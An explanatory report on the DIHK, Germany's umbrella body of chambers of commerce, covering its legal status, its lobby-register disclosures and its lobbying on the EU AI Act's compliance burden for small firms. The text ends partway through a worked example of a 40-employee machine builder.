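# The German chambers of commerce (DIHK) and their lobbying on the EU AI Act

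## What the DIHK is and what the AI Act requires

The Deutsche Industrie- und Handelskammer (DIHK) is the national body of Germany's 79 regional chambers of industry and commerce. Most German businesses must by law belong to one of these chambers, each called an Industrie- und Handelskammer (IHK). The DIHK represents them before the federal government and the EU institutions, with its head office in Berlin and another office in Brussels. Since August 2021 it has commented on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets duties for those who develop or use artificial intelligence. One of its recurring arguments concerns the burden on small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which the EU defines as having fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets.

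### The chamber system

An IHK is a public body, unlike chambers of commerce in Britain or the United States, which are voluntary associations. It supervises vocational training, issues certificates of origin for exports, licenses insurance brokers and represents the businesses in its district. Those businesses elect an assembly, which sets the budget and fees. Every company has one vote, but the election rules divide voters into groups and allot seats partly by each group's economic weight.

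Under the chamber law, the *Gesetz zur vorläufigen Regelung des Rechts der Industrie- und Handelskammern* (1956), anyone who is liable for trade tax and has business premises in a district belongs to that district's IHK. Craft businesses have their own chambers and belong to an IHK only for the non-craft part of their business. Farmers and members of the liberal professions belong only if they appear in the commercial register. On its web page *Network of German business*, the DIHK puts membership at more than three million companies. The Bundesregierung's *Bericht über die wesentlichen Entwicklungen und Perspektiven der Deutschen Industrie- und Handelskammer* (2023), which the federal economics ministry and the DIHK wrote for the Bundestag, gives about four million chamber members.

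The fee has two parts, a basic amount and a levy on profits. Sole traders and partnerships outside the commercial register pay nothing on a profit of up to €5,200, and most first-time founders pay nothing for two years if they earn no more than €25,000. Above that, the fee depends a good deal on where the business is located. *Kammerbericht 2023* (2023), by the Bundesverband für freie Kammern (bffk), an association of chamber critics, found a levy of 0.04 percent in Osnabrück and 0.3 percent in Dortmund. On taxable earnings of €100,000, a limited company would owe €40 in Osnabrück and €300 in Dortmund, plus the basic amount. The IHKs finance the DIHK through their own contributions, so a company helps to pay for the DIHK's work on the AI Act whether or not it agrees with the result.

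### The change of legal form in 2023

The DIHK traces its history to 1861. For most of that time it was a private association that the IHKs joined voluntarily, although companies had to belong to their IHK. Two judgments of the Federal Administrative Court made that arrangement untenable. The Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Energie's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes zur vorläufigen Regelung* (2020) recounts the first, from 2016, in which the court held that a company can demand that its IHK leave an umbrella body that has repeatedly overstepped the chambers' legal powers and is likely to do so again. On 14 October 2020 the court applied this rule and ordered one IHK to leave the DIHK.

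By spring 2021 at least five more such lawsuits were pending, and another IHK had given notice of its own accord. The government feared that the DIHK would lose both its funding and its claim to speak for business as a whole. The Bundestag amended the chamber law in August 2021, and on 1 January 2023 the DIHK became a public-law corporation with all 79 IHKs as compulsory members.

The new form brought new controls. The economics ministry supervises the DIHK, but checks only whether it acts lawfully. The Federal Court of Audit can examine its books. Any company that belongs to an IHK can sue the DIHK to stop it from exceeding its powers, or complain to an internal council. The federal government reported that the council had received no complaints up to December 2023. The first came in 2025–26, according to the council's report, and concerned a position paper on defence.

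### The duty to represent business as a whole

The chamber law gives the DIHK the task of representing the *Gesamtinteresse*, the overall interest of all IHK members, at national, European and international level. It must weigh and balance the interests of regions, trades and individual firms, and it must point out dissenting positions and make them public. The DIHK may not engage in collective bargaining, because the constitution reserves that for unions and employers' associations.

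A trade association has no such duty. The Bundesverband der Deutschen Industrie (BDI), the federation of German industry, is a private association with voluntary membership that represents industry's interests. In setting out the BDI's view of a planned amendment to the AI Act, Khubbeeva and Pühl (2026) could ask outright for an "industry-oriented refinement of the framework". The DIHK may not take sides in that way. Its members range from the kiosk owner to the DAX corporation, in the words of its 2021 statement on the Act. Some sell AI systems and others buy them, so a rule that relieves the seller of a duty may shift it to the buyer, who is also a member. According to the economics ministry, the duty to balance is what separates a chamber from a mere interest group, and a chamber must not act as one.

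The DIHK's statute, *Satzung der Deutschen Industrie- und Handelskammer* (2023), sets out how it arrives at a position. The general assembly, in which each IHK has one vote regardless of size, decides questions of fundamental importance. Between its meetings, a presidium of up to 33 people can determine the overall interest by a three-quarters majority, within the assembly's resolutions. Every federal state has at least one seat on the presidium, and economically stronger states have more. Advisory committees, made up mainly of people from member companies, contribute expertise. The president and the chief executive may derive more specific positions from the adopted resolutions, or delegate that work to staff, so a statement on a particular bill doesn't need a separate vote.

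The DIHK's papers on the AI Act follow this pattern. The first, *Zu dem Vorschlag der EU-Kommission für ein Europäisches Gesetz über Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), came from a cross-industry working group of committee members and IHK specialists. The group started from the DIHK's adopted economic and European policy positions and incorporated comments from IHKs and committee members. The DIHK's *Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) drew on comments from the IHKs, exchanges with member companies and, again, the adopted positions.

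Outsiders can check only part of this. The DIHK publishes the agendas and minutes of its assembly and presidium, but its committees meet in private. The nine-page 2021 statement records no dissenting view. Perhaps nobody dissented. The ministry reads the duty as applying only to especially contested questions on which members have voiced a minority view to their chamber. But the statement gives neither the number of respondents nor the size of their firms, so readers cannot tell how much smaller firms shaped it.

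### The dispute over compulsory membership

The bffk, which began as "IHK-Verweigerer" (IHK refusers), has campaigned since 1996 to make chamber membership voluntary. *Abschaffung der Pflichtmitgliedschaften in Wirtschafts- und Berufskammern* (2024), an entry in the Lobbyregister, the German register for lobbying of the Bundestag and federal government, still listed that aim in July 2026. The association argues that chambers will become lean and responsive service providers only when their members can leave.

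The bffk argues that the 2023 reform made matters worse. In its account, a court had found that the DIHK kept breaking the law, nobody took responsibility, and parliament responded by making it impossible for an IHK to leave. The bffk adds that critics in the regional assemblies had no part in the talks on the new statute. In a foreword to the same report, Janine Wissler, then a leader of the party Die Linke, accuses the chambers of charging small firms relatively more and favouring the interests of large ones. The last charge matters here because the DIHK often invokes small firms in its arguments about the AI Act.

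The chambers respond that compulsory membership makes them representative. In its half of the German government's report, the DIHK argues that only a body to which everyone belongs can give a complete picture of business opinion, and that electing assemblies and airing minority views keep that picture accurate. The economics ministry adds that this system gives a voice to SMEs without their own lobby, because the assemblies must reflect the regional economy. Fees rise with a firm's size and earnings, and the smallest firms are exempt.

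The Federal Constitutional Court also upheld compulsory chamber membership and fees in July 2017. It held that they restrict a company's freedom of action, but that the restriction is justified because representing the whole of business serves the public interest. This settles the legal question for now. The bffk itself reports that more recent lawsuits over chamber statements have also failed in Berlin, Hamburg, Stuttgart and Mannheim.

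However, these rulings concern whether the chambers may compel membership, so they don't answer Wissler's charge, which is about whether the chambers balance interests fairly. Wissler's foreword gives no figures on how fairly they do this, and the chambers' reply describes their rules but not the results.

### The AI Act in outline

The Act covers software that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The duties it imposes depend more on how a system is used than on the technology inside it. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted systems by risk, and the adopted text kept that scheme.

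The AI Act bans some practices, such as social scoring. Most of its duties apply to high-risk systems. For some lower-risk systems, such as chatbots, people must be told that they are dealing with a machine. The remaining systems, probably the great majority of business software, face almost no specific rules. Large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have a separate set of duties.

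The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is used for one of the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, exam grading, credit scoring and biometric identification. A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on machinery and medical devices, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside conformity check. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people.

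Duties also depend on a company's role. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer, which the 2021 proposal called a "user", uses the system professionally. A bakery chain that buys software to screen job applicants is a deployer. If it resells the software under its own brand, or substantially modifies it, it becomes a provider and takes on heavier duties.

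That load is considerable. Before a high-risk system reaches the market, its provider must

- run a risk-management process that continues for the life of the system,
- check the quality of the training and test data,
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logging,
- give deployers instructions and make human oversight possible,
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

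The provider also needs a quality management system and a conformity assessment, which it may carry out itself for most Annex III uses. Some biometric systems must be assessed by an outside body, and Annex I products follow the procedure in their own product law. Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards, are meant to make these requirements manageable. A firm that follows them can presume that it meets the legal requirements they cover. The deployer has fewer duties: it must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs for at least six months and tell employees before it uses such a system at work.

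The AI Act eases some duties for SMEs but does not exempt them. They may file simplified technical documentation, and they have priority access, generally free of charge, to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under an authority's guidance. Conformity assessment fees must reflect their size. Firms with fewer than ten staff may also simplify parts of the quality management system, provided they have no partner or linked companies. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For SMEs it is whichever is lower, so one with a turnover of €20 million risks at most €600,000.

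The timetable as adopted in 2024 ran in stages:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans, and the duty to ensure that staff have sufficient AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; deadline for member states to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the high-risk duties for Annex III uses |
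| 2 August 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex I products |

Companies have fought over the last two dates. In October 2025 the industry group EAIF (2025) was still working towards August 2026 for Annex III. A DIHK statement on the federal digital ministry's website correctly gives August 2027 for certification under Annex I, but it seems to apply the same date to outside checks on biometric systems. Those fall under Annex III, and their date in the 2024 text was a year earlier. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, postpones the high-risk duties. Germany missed the 2025 deadline for naming its authorities, and its 2026 implementing law names them.

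### DIHK statements on the Act

The DIHK's statements on the Act and its implementation include:

- **5 August 2021:** on the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. The author was still the private association.
- **10 October 2025:** on the ministry's draft of the German implementing law.
- **Before 19 November 2025:** on the [planned Digital Omnibus](DIHK statement).
- **After 19 November 2025:** on the Digital Omnibus as the Commission proposed it (DIHK statement).
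- **20 February 2026:** an update of the October statement on the implementing law.
- **17 March 2026:** a further update, the DIHK's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026).

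## What the lobby registers show about DIHK spending

The DIHK declared spending between €3.5 million and €4 million on lobbying the EU institutions in 2023. That sum covers the 60 subjects on its list, including the AI Act, packaging rules and the digital euro. There is no register figure for its lobbying in Berlin.

### The missing entry in Berlin

Web searches found no entry for the DIHK in the Lobbyregister, which started in January 2022. This is expected from 2023 onward, when the DIHK became a public-law corporation, because German law exempts such bodies from registering.

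It is less clear whether the DIHK was registered in 2022, when it was still a private association and private associations generally had to register. Under the *Lobbyregistergesetz* (2021), the law behind the register, a former lobbyist's entry stays on a public list for 18 months. The Bundestag stores the data for another 18 months and then deletes them. If the DIHK had an entry and gave it up when its legal form changed on 1 January 2023, the entry would have left public view around the middle of 2024.

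Such an entry might not have included a spending figure anyway. Until a reform in 2024, registrants could refuse to give financial details, as the housing federation GdW (2024) explained to its members.

### Who has to register

The law defines lobbying as any contact meant to influence, directly or indirectly, how the Bundestag or the federal government forms its views or makes decisions. In the ministries this includes contacts with officials down to heads of division. A lobbyist must register if at least one of five conditions applies:

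- it lobbies regularly,
- it intends to lobby over the long term,
- it lobbies for others on a repeated basis,
- it has made more than 30 lobbying contacts in the past three months,
- it pays someone else to lobby.

These conditions are easy to meet. According to the Bundestag's March 2024 handbook, lobbying usually counts as regular from the third contact, and an email counts as a contact even if nobody reads it. A position paper aimed at the general public does not count, and neither does a conversation that the official starts. An association normally lobbies on behalf of others because it represents its members. The DIHK has permanent staff who comment on federal bills for the IHKs and their member companies, so it would have to register if the law made no exceptions.

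The law makes 17 exceptions for lobbying the Bundestag, including ones for churches and political parties. The relevant one covers people who hold a public office or mandate, and public-law bodies that perform public tasks. It also applies to lobbying the federal government.

The second half of that exception took effect in March 2024. Before then, the law mentioned only those who hold "a public office or mandate", and lobbyists were unsure how broadly this applied. A June 2023 bill, the Bundestag's *Drucksache 20/7346* (2023), would have added public-law corporations as an example, but parliament adopted different wording that October. The new text, which the welfare association Der Paritätische reproduced in its *Lesehilfe zum Gesetz zur Änderung des Lobbyregistergesetzes* (2023), puts public-law bodies in a separate category. The 2024 handbook lists chambers among these bodies.

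Private-law bodies have to register even if the state controls them or a law gives them public tasks. The Bundestag's *Handbuch* of November 2022 was slightly looser and allowed a private body to stay off the register if it lobbied only on public tasks that the law had assigned to it directly. The DIHK might have relied on that exception in its last year as an association, which is another reason why the lack of an entry from 2022 doesn't show that it broke the rules.

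### The limit of the exemption

The exemption applies only "wenn und soweit" (if and to the extent that) a chamber's lobbying falls within the tasks the law has given it. A chamber that lobbies beyond those tasks has to register, and in principle it must then declare all its lobbying, including what would otherwise have been exempt.

This limit has some practical importance for the DIHK, which has overstepped the chambers' powers before. The complaint about its defence paper shows that people still disagree about where those powers end. Lobbying on the AI Act is less likely to exceed them, since the Act regulates which AI systems companies may sell and how they may use them. But if the DIHK lobbied outside its powers on an unrelated subject, it could have to declare its work on AI too.

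An exempt body may register voluntarily. It must then give the same information and meet the same deadlines as other registrants, and it faces the same fines. The form has an optional field in which a public-law body can state that the law requires it to lobby.

If the DIHK took this route, it would have to publish

- its yearly spending on lobbying, in steps of €10,000,
- the number of staff who lobby, in full-time posts,
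- the German and EU laws it is trying to influence, with its main position papers on them,
- its total income from contributions, and the name of any IHK that pays more than 10 percent of it,
- its annual accounts.

That would produce a German figure, but it wouldn't show what the DIHK spends on the AI Act, because the law requires one total, not an amount for each bill.

### The Munich ruling on a crafts chamber

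The Handwerkskammer für München und Oberbayern, the crafts chamber for Munich and Upper Bavaria, went to court to avoid joining Bavaria's lobby register. That register is separate from the federal one and covers lobbying of the Bavarian parliament and government. The Bavarian law still has the older wording, which exempts lobbying in the exercise of "a public office or mandate" and doesn't mention public-law bodies.

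The Bavarian parliament had taken the view that only natural persons could hold such an office or mandate. In court, the state argued that the register law does not distinguish between good and bad lobbying, and that what is good for the crafts trades isn't always good for the whole population. It also argued that a legal duty does not always amount to a public office. For example, parents have a legal duty to look after their children, but this does not make them office-holders.

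The chamber replied that it could not be a lobbyist because it was part of the public administration. The law required it to represent the crafts as a whole, the state supervised it, and the Bavarian court of audit audited its finances. It also pointed out that the register law applies to those who "want" to lobby, while a chamber is required to do so.

In its *Urteil v. 03.06.2025* (2025), the Munich administrative court (VG München) ruled in favour of the chamber but rejected some of the chamber's arguments. It held that the chamber did lobby, and that acting under a legal duty made no difference. The judges thought the law's exceptions should be read narrowly because the law is meant to create transparency. They also doubted that an organisation could hold a public office.

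The chamber won because the court read "mandate" as authority to act for someone else, which an organisation can have as well as a person. The court considered the mandate public because the Federal Administrative Court had already classed representing crafts interests as a legitimate public task. It also thought it fair to treat chambers better than private associations, since the state supervises chambers, the law fixes their tasks, and they must stay objective and consider other public interests.

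The ruling concerns a different register and a different kind of chamber, and it covers only the chamber's statutory tasks. Still, the DIHK's position under federal law looks stronger than the crafts chamber's was in Bavaria, because federal law now explicitly mentions public-law bodies.

### Whether the exemption makes sense

The best argument for the exemption is that the state already supervises chambers in ways it does not supervise private lobbies. When the Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Energie drafted the DIHK's new legal form in 2020, it expected the federal authorities to spend about €200,000 a year, mainly on auditing and supervising the new body. One legal commentator whom the VG München cites also makes a constitutional argument, that the exemption protects exchanges between one part of the state and another, which a lobby register is not meant to cover.

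But neither the ministry's supervision nor the audits require anyone to tell the public how much the DIHK spends on lobbying or which bills it works on, both of which a register entry would show.

The duty to stay objective is also a weak substitute, because a body can breach it. The Munich court cites, as authority for the duty, the 2020 judgment in which the Federal Administrative Court ordered an IHK to leave the DIHK.

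The Munich judges wrote that it was for the legislature to decide whether to narrow the exemption for the sake of transparency. The work involved in registering would probably not be a serious objection for the DIHK, because it already calculates comparable figures for Brussels.

### Registered neighbours

Bodies that do much the same work as the DIHK are in the Lobbyregister because they have a different legal form. One is the BDI, which shares a Berlin office building with the DIHK. Its July 2026 entry, *Bundesverband der Deutschen Industrie e.V* (Lobbyregister, 2026), runs to 132 pages.

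The crafts sector is a closer comparison. Its chambers are public-law bodies, but their umbrella organisation, the Zentralverband des Deutschen Handwerks (ZDH), is a registered association. Lobbyregister's *Zentralverband des Deutschen Handwerks (ZDH)* (2024) shows that the ZDH joined the register within two months of its start. The Bavarian IHKs also act together through an association, the BIHK, which Lobbyregister's *Bayerischer Industrie- und Handelskammertag (BIHK) e.V* (2025) classes as a grouping of chambers under private law.

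| Organisation | Legal form | Registered since | Length of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDI | Private association | 16 February 2022 | 132 pages (July 2026) |
| ZDH | Private association | 28 February 2022 | 24 pages (June 2024) |
| BIHK | Private association | 12 October 2022 | 4 pages (October 2025) |
| DIHK | Public-law corporation since 2023 | No entry found | – |

The page counts roughly indicate how much each body discloses, not how much it spends. The table also shows an odd effect of the 2023 reform, which put the DIHK under state supervision but gave it stronger grounds for staying out of the Lobbyregister. If the DIHK had remained an association like the ZDH, it would now have to register.

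### What the DIHK declares in Brussels

The DIHK has been in the EU Transparency Register since February 2009. LobbyFacts, a website that archives the register's data, reproduces the DIHK's entry as of 3 January 2025 in *Deutsche Industrie- und Handelskammer* (2025). For the financial year 2023, the DIHK reported lobbying costs in the band from €3,500,000 to €3,999,999 and declared no outside lobbying firms. It also reported paying about €370,000 in membership fees to other organisations that year, but did not say whether the band includes them.

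The entry lists 64 people, but most of them lobby the EU for only a small part of their working time:

| Share of working time | People | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11 | 11.00 |
| 75% | 4 | 3.00 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.50 |
| 25% | 13 | 3.25 |
| 10% | 33 | 3.30 |
| **Total** | **64** | **22.05** |

Dividing the cost band by 22.05 full-time posts gives an average cost of about €159,000 to €181,000 per post. This is not a salary figure, because lobbying costs usually include expenses such as office space and travel as well as pay.

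The entry doesn't give enough detail to work out what the DIHK spent on the AI Act. The DIHK names 60 EU files, adds that the list is incomplete, and gives neither money nor staff time for any of them. An equal split would assign the AI Act between €58,000 and €67,000, but this isn't a credible estimate, because it would assign the same amount to the regulation on euro notes and coins as legal tender. Some of the work also overlaps, because the list includes the Data Act, the proposed directive on AI liability and the general effort to cut reporting duties. In addition, the list is from January 2025, while the costs are from 2023.

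The declaration covers only the EU institutions, so it excludes the DIHK's work in Berlin, including its statements on the German implementing law. The archived entry has no figures for 2024 or 2025, so it doesn't show whether spending rose as the argument over delaying the Act began.

The DIHK also exerts some of its influence in Brussels through other bodies. It belongs to Eurochambres, the European federation of chambers, and declares a seat on the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on draft laws.

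### Meetings with the Commission

LobbyFacts also lists 84 meetings between the DIHK and the top of the European Commission from December 2014 to January 2025. According to the site, some meetings appear twice, so the true number is a little lower.

Only two of the 84 meeting entries mention artificial intelligence. Both meetings took place on 27 October 2022, while the Parliament and the member states were still working out their positions on the AI Act. One was with Christiane Canenbley from the staff of Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, and the other with Maurits-Jan Prinz from the staff of Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market. Both meetings also dealt with the Data Act.

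By comparison, the planned rules on companies' responsibility for their supply chains and the related topic of sustainable corporate governance came up in seven listed meetings in 2021 and 2022, one of them probably a duplicate. The AI Act seems to have been a minor subject for the DIHK at this level, though later meetings may have touched on it under broader headings. In October 2024 the DIHK discussed "administrative burden and competitiveness issues" with Valdis Dombrovskis's staff, and in January 2025 it discussed simplification with Stéphane Séjourné's staff.

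The list is also a poor guide to meetings with lower-ranking officials. For most of the period, the Commission published meetings only for commissioners, their close staff and directors-general, about 400 people. In January 2025 it extended the rule to around 1,500 officials (Euronews, 2025). Before then, the DIHK could have met the lower-ranking officials who worked on the text of the AI Act without any public record. The list also excludes meetings with members of the European Parliament, although 11 people from the DIHK had passes to the Parliament's buildings.

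## The DIHK's case on the burden for smaller firms

The DIHK has backed the AI Act's basic design since 2021 and does not want the Act repealed. It objects mainly to the work of applying it. The DIHK argues that a small firm must find out whether its software counts as AI, whether the use is high-risk and whether the firm is a provider or a deployer. The firm must do this despite unclear definitions and late guidance, often without enough legal expertise of its own. Much of this is plausible, but the DIHK has published little evidence of what the work costs.

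### What the DIHK supports

In August 2021 the DIHK endorsed the risk-based approach and argued that a European framework could strengthen trust in AI, especially among mid-sized firms. It accepted that people have a legitimate interest in knowing when they are dealing with AI, and suggested visible labels and a standard way to opt out. It also welcomed regulatory sandboxes.

The DIHK maintained its support during the trilogue, the final talks between Parliament, Council and Commission. Its *Zu den Trilogverhandlungen zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes über Künstliche Intelligenz (AI-Act)* (2023), published in July, called the risk-management duties broadly sensible. In November the DIHK (2023) urged the negotiators to agree quickly, although they still had major disagreements about general-purpose models. It also opposed replacing binding transparency rules for those models with a voluntary G7 code.

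In its October 2025 statement on the planned omnibus, the DIHK (2025) reported that individual member firms wanted to go much further and have some of the rules in Articles 8 to 27 deleted. These articles contain most of the high-risk requirements. The DIHK did not adopt this demand itself.

### The argument in detail

The oldest complaint is about the definition of AI. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI through a list of techniques that included statistical methods, search and optimisation. The DIHK objected that this would cover simple software that many firms already used. It wanted the definition to depend on how independently a system acts and whether it keeps learning.

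Legislators dropped the list, but the DIHK still finds the boundary unclear. Its example is a security program that monitors network traffic, detects anomalies and automatically blocks connections. It complains that the Commission's guidelines contain no concrete examples of such borderline cases. It fears that national courts will each draw the line differently, as it says they did with "personal data" under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

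The DIHK similarly argued that, in regulating high-risk systems, Annex III puts whole fields such as education and human resources under general suspicion, when the classification should be based on the specific use. It also wanted the classification to reflect whether a system makes decisions itself or only makes suggestions to a person.

The DIHK argues that compliance is a heavier burden for small firms. In July 2023 it wrote that risk management alone would mean "enormous costs" for SMEs and start-ups. In November it warned that recurring compliance costs could cancel out the gains from using AI, and that heavy regulation of general-purpose models could favour large developers. The economic reasoning is sound up to a point, since technical documentation costs roughly the same whether a firm sells ten copies of a system or ten thousand.

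Overlap with other laws adds to the work. The GDPR requires an impact assessment for risky data processing, and the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, some of which may be the same. Both laws also regulate IT security. The DIHK wants firms to be able to use one set of documents for both laws. It also sees a conflict between the two, because an accurate system may need sensitive data that the GDPR makes hard to use.

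Product law raises the same problem for makers of machines and medical devices. The DIHK proposes that either the more specific law take precedence or the legislator list the AI Act requirements that a firm already meets by following its sector's rules. The Act already does something similar for banks' quality management.

The DIHK's remaining complaint is that SMEs need more help with the Act. It points out that the German version runs to more than 140 pages, and that SMEs often lack the expertise and resources to deal with it. It asks for self-assessment tools, a catalogue of typical SME applications with their risk classes, and a "safe harbour" that would protect firms from later liability and sanctions if they followed defined standards. The safe harbour would go further than the presumption of conformity that harmonised standards already offer.

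The DIHK wants more detailed examples for more industries, but it also complains that the first guides and draft standards are so long that they add to the paperwork. A searchable catalogue might address both concerns.

### How the demands changed after 2021

By July 2023 the DIHK could report that the Parliament's draft included many of its 2021 demands. Other groups wanted similar changes, so this does not show that the DIHK's lobbying caused them. The table compares six of its demands with the law as adopted.

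| Demand | First made | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower definition of AI | 2021 | Mostly met: no list of techniques, and autonomy is a criterion |
| Judge the specific use, not the field | 2021 | Partly met: Article 6(3) exempts some uses, but never profiling |
| No double assessment of products | 2021 | Partly met: one procedure, but two sets of requirements |
| Power to remove uses from Annex III | July 2023 | Met |
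| Exemption for uncritical open-source AI | July 2023 | Largely met |
| At most transparency duties for general-purpose models | November 2023 | Not met: the most powerful models must also manage systemic risks |

The DIHK also lost a related argument about how to identify the most powerful models. It reported that many firms considered computing power a poor criterion, but the Act still uses a computing-power threshold.

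The July 2023 paper, unlike the 2021 statement, includes a minority view. Most firms agreed that the open-source exemption should not cover foundation models, the term then used for general-purpose models. According to a footnote, some firms wanted legislators to consider including them in the exemption.

*KI. Macht. Zukunft* (2025), a broader position paper that the DIHK's presidium adopted on 26 November, covers the AI Act as one of eight subjects, alongside electricity prices, data access and skills. It calls for consistent laws, practical checklists and new duties that start only after the relevant guidance and standards are out. It no longer asks for a narrower definition of AI or a shorter Annex III. The emphasis had moved from the content of the law to the conditions for applying it, although the October statement shows that the DIHK had not given up its complaints about definitions.

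### What the surveys show

The DIHK's main evidence is its annual digitalisation survey. *Digitalisierung in Deutschland* (2025) surveyed 5,381 firms between 11 and 29 November 2024. Of these, 31 percent named legal uncertainty as a challenge in going digital, which the DIHK cites in its papers as "nearly one in three".

This figure only weakly supports the argument about the AI Act. It concerns digitalisation in general, and more firms named time (60 percent), complexity (54 percent), money (42 percent), security risks (34 percent) and a lack of IT specialists (32 percent). Some firms that chose "complexity" may have had legal rules in mind, but the results do not show how many.

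The next survey ran from 10 to 28 November 2025 and covered 4,686 firms. About 44 percent of them had fewer than ten staff, and 87 percent had fewer than 250. However, the DIHK's *Künstliche Intelligenz, Souveränität und Resilienz* (2026) does not break down legal uncertainty by firm size, so it does not show whether small firms suffer from it more than large ones.

Neither edition reports a question about the AI Act, but the DIHK used the 2026 results to call for less bureaucracy around AI when it presented them (DIHK, *Digitalisation 2026*, 2026). Both editions print chart labels instead of the full questions. Slides from the Berlin IHK (2025), apparently based on the same questionnaire, give some of the wording, such as a question about a firm's main reasons for digitalisation.

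The surveys offer stronger evidence for the complaint about overlapping data rules. In November 2025, 60 percent of respondents named legal uncertainty as a challenge in using data, more than any other obstacle. But this may reflect the GDPR and the Data Act more than the AI Act.

In 2021 the DIHK warned that regulation could hold back the use of AI. The share of firms using AI rose from 12 percent in 2020 to 38 percent in 2024, and was about a third in 2025. The Act evidently did not prevent the rise, but this is only a rough check on the warning, because the high-risk duties had not yet started and the mix of firms changes from year to year.

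Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, asked firms about the Act directly, and 56 percent agreed that it creates more drawbacks than benefits (Bitkom, 2025). This is closer to the evidence the DIHK needs, though it measures opinion and not cost. According to Bitkom's press release *Durchbruch bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), the survey covered 604 firms with at least 20 staff, so it leaves out the smallest ones.

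### What compliance might cost

The DIHK has not estimated the cost of the Act's duties in euros in any of its papers. In March 2026 it disputed the German government's statement that the implementing law would cost businesses nothing and predicted "not insignificant" costs, but gave no figure.

When it proposed the Act in 2021, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Together that is between 5 and 9 percent of the system's value. It estimated that human oversight would cost users of such systems €5,000 to €8,000 a year. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because they predate three years of changes to the text.

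Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes a higher estimate to the Commission, of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. The article is on a small news site, so it is a poor basis for a firm conclusion. But even the lower estimates would matter to a small firm with a single high-risk product, while a firm that only uses a chatbot would face none of these costs.

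Lobbyists sometimes use a much larger number. The KI Bundesverband's *Statement of the German AI Association on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites projected savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 as proof of how large the problem is for start-ups and SMEs. That figure is weak evidence of the AI Act's burden because it covers the whole digital package, which also changes the GDPR, cookie rules and the Data Act (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

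Criticism that the Act is too demanding also comes from outside business groups. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the requirements for high-risk systems excessive and thinks the 2026 amendment provided more time without fixing them.

### The case against the DIHK

One objection is that the expensive parts of the Act will never apply to most small firms. The DIHK's own survey gives this some support. In 2025 the most common use of AI, at 78 percent, was generating text, images or code, and no other use exceeded 43 percent. Using AI to write advertising copy or software is not normally high-risk under the Act.

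The DIHK would reply that a firm has to check before it knows this, and that the answer can change when staff find a new use for a general-purpose tool. This is a fair point, but the burden of checking only justifies a good catalogue of examples, not lighter duties for firms that do build high-risk systems.

Critics can also point to the relief for SMEs, such as simpler documentation and lower maximum fines. The DIHK answers that small firms need practical help as well. In March 2026 it asked the authorities to show them how to reach a lower risk class by changing how they use an AI system. Such advice would be useful if the change made the system safer, for example by leaving the decision to a person, but less welcome if firms only learned to describe the same use differently.

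The hardest objection for the DIHK to answer is that duties on providers protect small buyers. A firm without AI experts cannot inspect a supplier's training data, so it benefits when the law requires the supplier to inspect it. The DIHK largely agrees. In 2021 it wanted firms that rent AI as a service to be able to rely on the supplier's declaration or a label. In November 2023 it accepted that documentation duties for model developers would make it easier for small firms to use large companies' models.

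But one of its 2025 demands conflicts with this. The DIHK wants firms that build AI into their products and pass them on to customers to count only as distributors, who mainly have to check that the required marking and documents are there. This would relieve small manufacturers and software houses. Their customers, many of them also IHK members, would have to rely on a supplier further up the supply chain who may know little about the finished product. The DIHK does not explain who would be responsible for that product.

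### Example: a firm with 40 employees

Suppose a machine builder with 40 employees uses AI in three ways. It runs a customer chatbot, buys software that ranks job applicants and builds AI into a machine it sells. The firm is an SME, but too large for the relief that the 2024 text reserves for firms with fewer than ten staff.

The table uses the Act as adopted in 2024. The 2026 amendment delays some of the duties. It also simplifies obligations for smaller organisations, as Philip Haynes writes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

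| Use | Role | Risk | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, bought ready-made | Deployer | Low | AI literacy of staff; the supplier must make sure customers know it is a machine |
| Software that ranks applicants | Deployer | High (Annex III) | Follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it, keep logs, tell applicants |
| AI safety function in a machine | Provider | High (Annex I) if the machine needs an outside check | All provider duties, from risk management to conformity assessment |

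The chatbot creates little compliance work as long as the firm buys it and uses it as supplied. The DIHK's complaint about unclear roles applies if the firm connects a general-purpose model to its own manuals and offers the result under its own name. The firm may then be the provider, and would have to make sure that customers know they are talking to a machine. The DIHK names simple chatbots that draw on external knowledge as a case in which firms struggle to tell whether they are providers. The extra duty is light, so most of the work is in finding out whether it applies.

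The recruitment software is clearly high-risk, because ranking applicants is an Annex III use and the exemption for narrow tasks does not cover software that profiles people. In this case, the DIHK objects to the breadth of Annex III and to the Act's overlap with the GDPR, under which the firm will probably also need an impact assessment. The Act reduces some of this work by requiring the supplier to provide information that the firm can use in its assessment.

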